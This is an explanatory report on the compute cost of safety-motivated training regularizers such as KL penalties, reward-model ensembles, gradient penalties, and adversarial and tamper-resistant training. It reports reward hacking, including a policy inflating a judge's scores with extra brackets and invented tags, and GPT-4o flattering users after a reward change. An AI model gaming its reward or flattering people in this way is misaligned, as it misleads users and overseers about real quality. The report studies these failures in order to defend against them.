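# Compute overhead as a barrier to adopting safety-motivated training regularizers

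## What these regularizers do and why their cost might matter

A safety-motivated regularizer is a term, constraint or procedure that developers add to a model's training to make the model safer or harder to attack, rather than to raise its score on the task. Most of these methods add computation to every training step. Some need an extra run through a second model, others need several scoring models instead of one, and the most compute-intensive simulate an attacker during training. The question is whether the added expense keeps developers from using these methods.

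Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants, observes that many regularization techniques appear in the literature and then disappear from the next model in the same line of research. He attributes this to researchers using them to stabilize an experimental setup and dropping them once they can simplify it, which has little to do with compute. Writers on AI safety often emphasize cost instead. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the standard objection to compute-heavy safety, which is that a lab that pays for it gets undercut by one that doesn't.

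### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant.

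Both stages use forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the model on an input to get its output. A backward pass works back through the model to compute the gradient, which lists how each parameter should change. Most of the overheads discussed here come from extra forward or backward passes.

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a batch of prompts and generates several responses, or rollouts, to each. A scoring system rates the rollouts, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generation is slow because the policy produces each response one token at a time. In the mathematics experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), generation took 7.4 seconds on average, compared with 60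 milliseconds for the update. A regularizer that adds an extra pass can therefore make the update much longer while adding little to the time for the whole training step.

When no simple rule captures quality, developers get the scores from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model is trained to give the preferred one a higher score. This training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can use a rule-based reward instead. They can also have another language model grade the response.

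Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of training compute. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made rule-based rewards popular in early 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), on top of 2.8 million for pretraining. Lambert, who gives these figures, puts the share at about 5 percent and says that post-training compute has grown dramatically since. A method that increased the compute for reinforcement learning by a fifth would have added about 1 percent to R1's total. The increase would be proportionally larger for a model that spends a larger share of its compute on reinforcement learning.

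### Reward hacking

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving the real aim. Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated this on school mathematics problems. They trained a small policy of half a billion parameters against a somewhat larger judge model, which saw the problem, the true answer and the policy's response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. Without any regularizer, the policy began filling its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while real accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. When they repeated the run with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent over training.

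Researchers call the general pattern over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while true quality improves only at first and then often declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples, because the policy does get better at raising the proxy score, but that score is an imperfect measure of quality.

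It happens in products too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Models have since improved on at least some measures. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that finds the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That result alone doesn't show which training method deserves the credit or how much compute it required.

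### Five families of method

The KL penalty, reward-model ensembles and penalties on sharp solutions guard against reward hacking. Adversarial training and tamper-resistant training guard against people who try to make the model misbehave.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, so that the policy stays where the proxy reward is still accurate. In the common form, the policy maximizes R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response *y* on prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This requires an extra forward pass of the reference model over every rollout and enough memory to hold that model.

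A reward-model ensemble scores each response with several reward models, so that a flaw in one is harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues used five and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This requires training five reward models instead of one and running all five on every response.

Penalties on sharp solutions are based on the idea that a hacked reward often sits on a narrow peak, where a slight change to the policy's parameters would lose the high score, while genuine improvement sits on flatter ground. Ackermann and colleagues penalize the squared size of the gradient. The gradient of this penalty depends on second derivatives, so they approximate it by computing the original gradient again at slightly shifted parameters, which adds another forward and backward pass to each update.

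Adversarial training protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, and against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard definition:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

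Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, *x* is an input, *y* is the right output, L is the loss (a measure of error) and δ is a change the attacker is allowed to make to the input. The inner maximization finds the most damaging change, and the outer minimization trains the model to behave well despite it. The inner search accounts for all the extra compute. When the attacker must choose actual tokens, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the attack, and one widely used search method needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to build a single attack.

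Tamper-resistant training aims to preserve a model's safeguards after its developer publishes the parameters and anyone can train it further. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress a model's refusals, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. Before each update to the defended model, the method runs attacks of 64 training steps and measures how well the safeguard survived.

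Some researchers would call only some of these five methods regularizers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for penalties on how much a model's output shifts under small changes, and treats adversarial training separately. It concludes that regularization usually takes less compute than adversarial training but is often weaker against targeted attacks. The broader definition suits a question about compute overhead because it includes both methods that add one pass and methods that add thousands.

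### Where compute sits among the alignment taxes

People usually discuss the cost of safety as an "alignment tax", which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. Jan Leike, who worked on this kind of training at OpenAI, divides it into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike measures it as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the baseline's performance. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, payment for human feedback, and compute. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model built on GPT-3, his rough guess was 5 to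 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release, which he says fell from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three as OpenAI reused its data and code.

In this scheme, compute overhead in training is a development tax, though it can turn into either of the other two. If the developer has a fixed number of processors, a slower step means a later release. If the budget and the date are both fixed, the run has to be shorter, and the model may be weaker. Leike thought most of the development costs he considered were independent of model size, but an extra forward pass takes more compute in a larger model.

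On the other hand, developers incur training overhead once per model, while a performance tax recurs every time someone uses the model. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but he set no such threshold for development costs. More recent theory has also focused on performance. Young (2026) writes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that nobody had formally characterized the tax. The paper defines it by how much the direction for safety in a model's internal representations overlaps with the directions for capability, and does not include compute.

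Per-step overhead is the extra time or arithmetic that a method adds to one training step, while compute to target is the total needed to reach a given result, or the number of steps times the compute per step. A regularizer that adds only 2 percent to each step but doubles the number of steps more than doubles the total compute. One that adds 50 percent per step may still save compute overall if it prevents a collapse like the one with the brackets. Neither measure includes the search for good settings. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, so tuning each new strength parameter adds compute that timing a single step doesn't capture.

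### What would count as evidence

The most direct support for the claim would be a developer saying that it left a method out of its own model because of cost. Researchers do cite cost. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls adversarial training for language models "extremely expensive" and gives that as the reason nobody had reported success with it against prompt injection. But that explains a gap in the research literature, not a product decision, and people who propose an efficient method have some incentive to stress how expensive the alternatives are.

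Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes finding ways to pay the alignment tax from finding ways to reduce it, according to the EA Forum page. If compute is the barrier, reducing the tax should lead developers to adopt these methods, and whether they do is stronger evidence than most. Xhonneux and colleagues have already cut the compute of one form of adversarial training by a factor of 299, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists reward-model ensembles that share most of their parameters across members or average several models into one. This test can miss adoption because developers may use a method without mentioning it, a warning Lambert attaches to his own survey of training reports.

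If developers rejected a method that adds little compute, that would be evidence against the claim that compute overhead is a barrier to adoption. The KL penalty is the obvious candidate, since it needs only one added forward pass per rollout and several developers have dropped it from training with rule-based rewards. Lambert connects this with longer training runs, rewards that are less prone to over-optimization, and the wish to let the policy explore. Ackermann and colleagues say that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Slower training is also a form of compute overhead, but it comes from needing more training to reach a given level of performance, and reducing the compute used by the added forward pass would not change that.

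When a method needs a lot of compute and also has disappointing results, it is hard to tell which of the two keeps developers from adopting it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined several real reward hacks and found that ensembles did not prevent them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests that this is because some failures are common to every member. A developer who declines to run five reward models may be saving compute, or may doubt that five are much better than one. The same difficulty arises with the tamper-resistant training method of Tamirisa and colleagues, which spends compute on simulated attacks and also lowers accuracy on harmless questions by 10.6 percentage points on average. A developer who passes it over could be avoiding either the extra compute or the loss of accuracy. A version that used less compute but lost the same accuracy would help to tell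 which.

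## Calculating the extra compute of each method

Almost all of a language model's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, and the parameter count is enough to estimate the number of operations. For each token, a dense model (one that uses every parameter on every token) multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so a full training pass takes about 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the 2N and 6N estimates, and later papers still use them to estimate training compute.

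*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, divides the backward pass into two halves of 2N each. One half computes how the error changes with a layer's inputs, and the other computes how it changes with the layer's parameters. In adversarial training, the search for a damaging input leaves the parameters unchanged, so each step of the attack can skip the second half and takes about 4N.

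These rules leave out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. Attention's share of the compute grows with the length of the text. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a typical internal width of 4,096, it adds about a third to the arithmetic at 16,000 tokens. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, calculates that the backward pass of attention takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, the same ratio as in the rest of the network. Longer texts therefore increase the compute for both passes by similar proportions and hardly change how the methods compare.

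### A worked example with 7 billion parameters

At this size, a forward pass takes 14 billion operations per token and an ordinary update takes 42 billion. We assume that every extra model is as large as the policy and that each extra pass covers as many tokens as the update.

The reference model in a KL penalty runs only a forward pass, so it adds 2N. A reward-model ensemble adds 2N for each member beyond the first, or 8N for five members. Ten attack steps on the inputs add 40N. The finite-difference gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues repeats the forward and backward passes at shifted parameters, which adds 6N.

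An exact second-order term requires differentiating the gradient. An ordinary gradient takes three matrix multiplications per layer, one forward and two backward. Differentiating each of these takes two more, which adds six for a total of nine, or 18N. The ordinary update already includes the first three, so the extra compute is 12N.

In tamper-resistant training, each simulated fine-tuning step is a full training step, which takes 6N. A loop of K steps, plus one more pass to measure how well the safeguard survived and compute the update, adds 6N(K + 1). Tamirisa and colleagues simulate 64 steps, which adds 390N. Computing the exact gradient would also require differentiating back through all 64 steps, which would raise each step from 6N to 18N and the total to 1,158N.

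| Method | Extra operations per token | Extra for a 7B model (billions) | Update plus extra, relative to an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update (6N) | none | 0 | 1.0× |
| Reference-model pass | 2N | 14 | 1.3× |
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | 6N | 42 | 2.0× |
| Five reward models instead of one | 8N | 56 | 2.3× |
| Exact second-order term | 12N | 84 | 3.0× |
| Ten attack steps on the inputs | 40N | 280 | 7.7× |
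| 64 simulated fine-tuning steps | 390N | 2,730 | 66× |
| The same, with exact gradients | 1,158N | 8,106 | 194× |

Two common practices lower some of these ratios. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises the ordinary update to 8N and lowers the reference model's extra compute from a third of the update to a quarter. Some developers also make several updates from each batch of rollouts. These updates share one reference pass, so with four updates of 6N each, the extra compute falls to a twelfth of their total.

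The figure for exact second-order terms is the least certain. Their main computation is a Hessian-vector product, which measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move in one direction. By the count above, this product takes three times the arithmetic of a gradient. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes a typical upper limit of five times a gradient's running time, but in a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the product was "not much more expensive than computing a gradient" across several network architectures.

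### Why arithmetic is a poor guide to time

Generating a token takes one forward pass, so generation involves about a third as much arithmetic as the update, but it usually takes several times as long. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Generation took 133.6 seconds of a 185.3-second step and the update took 31.4 seconds, so each arithmetic operation took roughly thirteen times as long during generation as during the update.

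Generation is limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read from its own memory. To produce the next token, the hardware has to read all 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model (at two bytes per parameter), but it does only two operations with each parameter for each response in progress. Modern processors can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so they are idle for much of generation. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of parameters and cached attention data as the main limit on speed. During the update, the responses are already complete, so the hardware can process thousands of tokens for each parameter it reads.

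Uneven response lengths waste more time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a run with a 7-billion-parameter model in which half of the responses finished within 13 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last one took 88. Synchronous training updates the model only after the whole batch is finished, so processors that finish early sit idle. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first processor to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generation stage.

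What a developer experiences is therefore the extra time as a fraction of the whole step:

overhead = extra time / (generation time + scoring time + update time)

If a regularizer multiplies the update time by *m*, the overhead is (*m* − 1) times the update's share of the total step time. When the update takes 20 percent of the step, a method that doubles the update time adds 20 percent to the step time. Ten attack steps, which add as much work as 6.7 updates, would still add 133 percent.

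In the run that Iso and colleagues timed, doubling the update would add 17 percent to the step time. Their timings also give an estimate for the KL penalty, because their system runs a forward pass over the finished rollouts to recompute the policy's probabilities, and a reference model of the same size would do the same work. That pass took 17.9 seconds, so a reference model would add about 10 percent. An estimate from the operation count alone would be lower, at a third of the update time, or about 6 percent of the step. The gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues used added 90 milliseconds to a step of about 7.5 seconds, or about 1 percent.

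### Measured step times

Other researchers have timed larger models and different workloads. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics, on code, and on tasks graded by a language model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to speed up rollouts and also times 60 training steps on requests recorded from a production system. *EfficientRollout*, *History Rhymes* and Gholipour and colleagues report the share of time spent on generation but give no separate figure for the update, so their values in the last column are upper limits that count all the remaining time as update.

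| Source | Set-up | Generation's share of the step | Overhead if the update took twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, mathematics | 72% | 23% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, code | 66% | 21% |
| Iso and colleagues | 8B, already trained to reason | 72% | 17% |
| Iso and colleagues | 8B, straight from pretraining | 66% | 21% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B | 64% on average | at most 36% |
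| Gholipour and colleagues | production requests | 49% | at most 51% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same, with long reasoning | 58% | at most 42% |
| *History Rhymes* | mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | at most 9% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | under 5% |

Generation takes a larger share of each step's time as responses get longer, so an extra pass in the update matters least when training models that reason at length. It matters more when generation is faster. Iso and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them all at once. This cut generation to 87 seconds and left the update at about 30, so doubling the update would add 22 percent instead of 17. Using more processors for generation has a similar effect. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model generated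 its rollouts on 64 processors in parallel, and the update alone took 104 to 115 seconds. A regularizer that doubled the update time would add almost two minutes to every step.

Ensembles add to the scoring time instead. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the time for reward models negligible, because they run a single forward pass and generate no text. That is reasonable for one small reward model, but four additional ones as large as the policy could add nearly 40 percent if they ran one after another on the same processors and each took as long as the forward pass that Iso and colleagues timed. Developers can avoid much of this by scoring each response as soon as it is complete, while others are still being generated, as Gao and colleagues do.

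Supervised training and pretraining involve no generation or scoring, so the overhead is the extra time divided by the update time, and the ratios in the table of operation counts apply in full. A finite-difference penalty would roughly double the compute for a pretraining run. For DeepSeek R1, that would have added 2.8 million GPU-hours, whereas the same penalty during its reinforcement learning would have added about 29,000 if the update took a fifth of each step. The adversarial training of Xhonneux and colleagues and the tamper-resistant training of Tamirisa and colleagues are both forms of supervised fine-tuning, so the ratios apply in full to their extra passes too, although fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining.

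### Memory and communication

A method that adds little arithmetic can still need more memory than the hardware has. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 112 gigabytes, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. The extra memory holds the gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters, and the two running averages per parameter kept by the usual optimizer, Adam. A frozen reference model of this size therefore adds about an eighth to the training total, and five reward models of this size add 70 gigabytes.

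Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that frozen models need no gradients or optimizer data, so a developer can store them at lower precision, move them to cheaper memory, or run them as a separate service on other machines. A critic, an extra model that some reinforcement-learning methods train alongside the policy to predict its reward, lacks this flexibility.

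Second-order terms need extra memory because the software must record how it computed a gradient in order to differentiate it. The fast attention routines in PyTorch, a widely used training library, don't support second derivatives. A run that needs second derivatives must therefore use a slower attention routine, even for steps that don't compute them.

In *FlashBoB*, Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) measured the overhead of an optimizer that computes second derivatives once every ten steps, using a small GPT-2 model. By operation count, the second derivatives should add at most about 30 percent. The run took 3.30 hours with the standard software and 1.52 hours with an attention routine the researchers wrote for this purpose. Ordinary steps took 1.23 of those 1.52 hours, so the overhead was about 24 percent with the new routine, compared with about 170 percent without it. Peak memory also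 fell from about 30 to 14 gigabytes per processor. Both runs ended with nearly the same loss, so the differences in time and memory came from the software rather than the mathematics.

Simulated fine-tuning needs even more memory if the developer wants exact gradients. Keeping a 14-gigabyte copy of the parameters at each of 64 steps takes 896 gigabytes. The developer can instead keep fewer copies and recompute the rest, but this further increases the computation.

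Large models also run across many processors, which have to exchange data, and operation counts don't include this traffic. A finite-difference penalty needs the gradient over the whole batch before it can shift the parameters, so processors that each hold part of the batch must combine their gradients twice per update instead of once. A reference model adds little traffic because its parameters never change, so there are no updates to send.

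### When generation and training overlap

Many developers now use asynchronous training, in which one group of processors generates rollouts while another updates the policy on earlier ones. Each step then takes about as long as the slower group needs, rather than the sum of both times. A regularizer in the update does not lengthen the step as long as the training group would otherwise be waiting for rollouts. Once the training group becomes the slower one, any further time the regularizer adds lengthens the step by the same amount.

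Iso and colleagues also timed such a system, with twelve machines generating and four training. The training machines waited 10.4 seconds for rollouts in each 75-second step, so an extra pass of up to about ten seconds could have run during the wait without lengthening the step. Speculative decoding cut the wait to 0.6 seconds and the step to 60.5 seconds, after which almost any added work would have lengthened the step.

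A developer can restore the balance by moving machines from generation to training, but this only spreads the extra work over the whole cluster, and total processor time still goes up. Overlapping generation and training also has a drawback, because the policy learns from responses that an older version of itself produced. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between idle hardware and outdated samples. Gao and colleagues report that many practitioners hesitate to train asynchronously because it can lower accuracy. With synchronous training, the full duration of the extra pass is added to the training time.

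### Compute to target

Compute to target accounts for the number of steps a run needs, which step time does not. Gholipour and colleagues compare methods in the same way, and note that a method that uses less compute but never reaches the chosen level of quality is not more efficient. A method with a per-step overhead of *h* has no net overhead if it reduces the number of steps by a fraction *h*/(1 + *h*). For example, a method with an overhead of 20 percent has to reduce the number of steps by a sixth.

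This example uses the 185.3-second step from Iso and colleagues, with invented step counts. If an unregularized run reaches its target in 1,000 steps, it takes 51.5 hours. A gradient penalty that doubles the update time makes each step 31.4 seconds longer, but if it also steadies training enough to reach the target in 800 steps, the run takes 48.2 hours. If a KL penalty adds only 17.9 seconds per step but slows learning so that the run needs 1,300 steps, the run takes 73.4 hours. Only about 5 of the 21.9 extra hours would remain if the penalty didn't slow learning. The other 17 come from the additional steps.

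In the GPT-2 runs of Givans and colleagues, the second-order optimizer made slightly better progress per step than an ordinary optimizer but took more time to reach a given loss. After the same number of steps, its loss was 3.666, compared with 3.676 for the ordinary optimizer. Its steps took longer on average, and the custom attention routine reduced the gap in training time without closing it. The difference in loss was small, and each optimizer was run only once.

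Published comparisons rarely allow such a calculation. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for speeding up rollouts, and only 12 have reported results showing both faster rollouts and a reduction in the rollout work the model needs to learn. The result also depends on the target. If the target is a score on a mathematics benchmark, the calculation ignores any resistance to jailbreaks that a regularizer adds, so its compute looks wasted. If the target includes resistance to attack or to reward hacking, a run without the regularizer may never reach it, however fast its steps are.

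### Tuning and engineering time

Every regularizer also has settings to tune. Ackermann and colleagues searched over a grid of strengths for each method and each model size. If a developer tries five strengths in full runs, and the method adds 17 percent per step, the search uses as much compute as 5.85 ordinary runs. Of the 4.85 extra runs, 4 come from the search and 0.85 from the added work per step. A finite-difference penalty has a second setting, the size of the shift in the parameters, so trying five values of each would take 25 runs. Ackermann and colleagues found that their results didn't depend much on either setting, which suggests that a coarser search would be enough. Developers can also tune on small models, if they trust the best values to carry over to large ones.

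Engineering effort is harder to convert into operations. Ackermann and colleagues shifted only some of the model's parameters and capped the size of the intermediate gradients to keep training stable. Gao and colleagues wrote 6,600 lines of Python on top of an existing training system to speed up its steps. The attention routine from Givans and colleagues still lacks some features, so a laboratory that uses a different form of attention would have to extend it. Lambert writes that training a language model often involves technical teams of tens to hundreds of people. The time they spend doesn't grow in proportion to N, so a week spent getting a regularizer to work is a small part of the expense of a very large model but may be the largest part for a 7-billion-parameter one.

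## Experiments on penalizing sharp solutions

Ackermann and colleagues reported how much time the gradient penalty adds to training and how it affects reward hacking. Computing the penalty exactly would triple the arithmetic in each update, so they used two shortcuts that reduce the extra work to a small part of a training step. The resulting method beat the KL penalty in most of their experiments. If compute is the main barrier to adoption, this method should be relatively easy to adopt.

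### Why a hacked reward might sit on a sharp peak

In the school mathematics experiment, the policy trained without a regularizer got undeserved scores from its judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags. A small change to such a policy's parameters could disrupt this pattern and lose the score. A policy that has learned arithmetic would keep most of its score after the same change, because a correct answer stays correct when its wording shifts a little.

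The hack is therefore a narrow peak in the proxy reward, with a large gradient on its sides. Penalizing the size of the gradient steers training toward flatter regions. In that experiment, the gradient grew as the hacking began.

Ackermann and colleagues formalize this idea mathematically, starting with the parameters. Within a small region, the reward can change by at most the largest gradient in the region times the distance moved. If the gradients around a policy are small, its reward therefore changes little when its parameters change slightly.

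The argument then moves from parameters to responses by treating each response as a point in a continuous space and the policy as a bell curve of fixed width around an average response. Changing the parameters moves that average, so a reward that barely changes when the parameters move must also barely change when the average response moves. If the proxy reward is also smooth, meaning its slope never changes abruptly, the policy will rarely produce two similar responses with very different scores.

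Finally, the argument assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so that two responses a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ, for some constant L. If the proxy scores of two such responses differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy has exaggerated the difference. The error is the proxy's excess Bradley-Terry loss, which measures how much worse it predicts people's choices than the true reward would. This excess is at least

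2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

where P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the excess is at least 0.13P. Flatter solutions make these pairs rarer and so lower the minimum error. They don't put a maximum on it, because a proxy can also be wrong in ways that change gradually.

Language models don't fit these assumptions well because their responses are sequences of separate tokens, with no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in the model's internal representations, where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. Even then, "the answer is 42" and "the answer is 43" are close by most measures, though only one is correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this problem for reasoning tasks, so the case for using the penalty on language models is mainly experimental.

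One such experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model in place of human judgment so that the "true" reward was known. In a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gradient, the sharpness of the solution and the error of the training reward model all fell together late in each stage of training. The researchers measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward across 32 random shifts of the parameters. In another run, a strong gradient penalty reduced the reward model's error below its starting value, while the other two regularizers tested did not. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the penalty and observed the effect on the error.

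### The exact penalty and the finite-difference estimate

The policy maximizes

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the parameters, J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training requires the gradient of this whole expression. The gradient of the squared norm is 2H∇J, where H is the Hessian, a table with one second derivative for every pair of parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this table has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Software can compute the product H∇J without building the table, by differentiating the gradient calculation itself, but this is the step that triples the arithmetic.

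The finite-difference estimate avoids second derivatives. Writing L = −J for the loss, it is

H∇L(φ) ≈ [∇L(φ + ε∇L(φ)) − ∇L(φ)] / ε

The software computes the ordinary gradient, shifts the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size ε, shows how the gradient changes in that direction. The software then restores the original parameters and updates them.

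Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compared the estimate with the exact calculation on image classifiers. Training with the estimate was more than twice as fast on a standard type of network, and it produced more accurate models when the step size ε was fairly large. With a large step, the estimate averages the curvature along a line instead of measuring it at one point, which seems to help. It isn't clear that these results carry over to language models, because Ackermann and colleagues used a much smaller step of 0.001 and did not report a comparison with the exact penalty.

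Their notation is also inconsistent by a factor of two or more. The finite difference approximates H∇L, which is half the gradient of the squared gradient norm, but they write it as equal to that gradient. For example, if L = 3φ², the gradient is 6φ, its square is 36φ², and the derivative of that square is 72φ, but the finite difference gives [6(φ + 6εφ) − 6φ]/ε = 36φ. Their update rule then multiplies the estimate by γ/2, while their pseudocode multiplies it by γ.

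| Where γ appears | Multiple of H∇L in the update | Penalty this corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | 2γ | γ‖∇J‖² |
| Written update rule | γ/2 | (γ/4)‖∇J‖² |
| Pseudocode | γ | (γ/2)‖∇J‖² |

The pseudocode follows Karakida and colleagues' convention. The discrepancy doesn't affect the reported scores, which come from the code that was run. But with the published values of γ, someone who implemented the written update rule would apply half the regularization strength in the pseudocode, and someone who implemented the stated objective would apply twice the pseudocode's strength.

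### Reusing the same rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the gradient is an average over responses that the policy produces. The finite-difference estimate should therefore strictly use new responses from the shifted policy to compute the gradient at the shifted parameters. Generation takes most of the step, so producing a second set would almost double the running time. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original responses instead.

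They compared simply reusing the old responses with two more careful methods on the Reddit task. One method generated new responses, and the other weighted each old response by how much more or less likely the shifted policy was to produce it, which takes two extra forward passes. They ran each method once at each of four penalty strengths. At its best strength, simple reuse won 58.4 percent of comparisons against reference summaries, compared with 54.6 percent for reweighting and 53.0 percent for new responses.

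Reuse probably works because the shift is so small. The weights averaged about 1 and stayed between roughly 0.6 and 1.4, so the two policies were nearly the same. New responses also add random variation to the difference between the gradients. The ranking is uncertain, because reuse did worst of the three at the weakest penalty, and with one run per setting some of the gaps may be chance. Still, the experiment suggests that reuse sacrifices little.

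### Effects on reward hacking

The main comparison used Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled the better response in each pair to provide training data for the reward model, and later compared the finished policies' responses with reference responses. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each regularizer and stopped each run according to its win rate during training. The reference resets in the table are a variant of the KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy.

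| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularizer | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty performed best at every model size. Its lead over the KL penalty was less than two percentage points in the smaller models and 6.4 points in the largest, where the researchers tried only one strength for the gradient penalty and two for the KL penalty. The figures for the model with 1.5 billion parameters come from one of three repetitions, and the other two show how much the results vary.

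The differences were larger on the GSM8K school mathematics problems when a language model graded the answers. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed to 1.9 percent accuracy without a regularizer, but reached 55.5 percent with the KL penalty and 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty. Each of these figures comes from a single run. The policy with half a billion parameters had three runs per method and showed the same order, averaging 20.7 percent without a regularizer, 24.2 percent with the KL penalty and 41.0 percent with the gradient penalty.

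A rule-based check of the final answer gave fewer opportunities for reward hacking, and the larger policy reached 72.9 percent accuracy without a regularizer. The gradient penalty raised this to 75.7 percent. In the smaller policy, it raised accuracy from 52.1 to 56.2 percent, while the KL penalty lowered it to 44.2 percent. Without a regularizer, the smaller policy over-optimized the formatting part of the reward. A related failure appeared on MATH, a harder dataset. After the first 250 steps, the unregularized policy got worse on most of the harder questions, while the policy with the gradient penalty mostly held or improved its accuracy.

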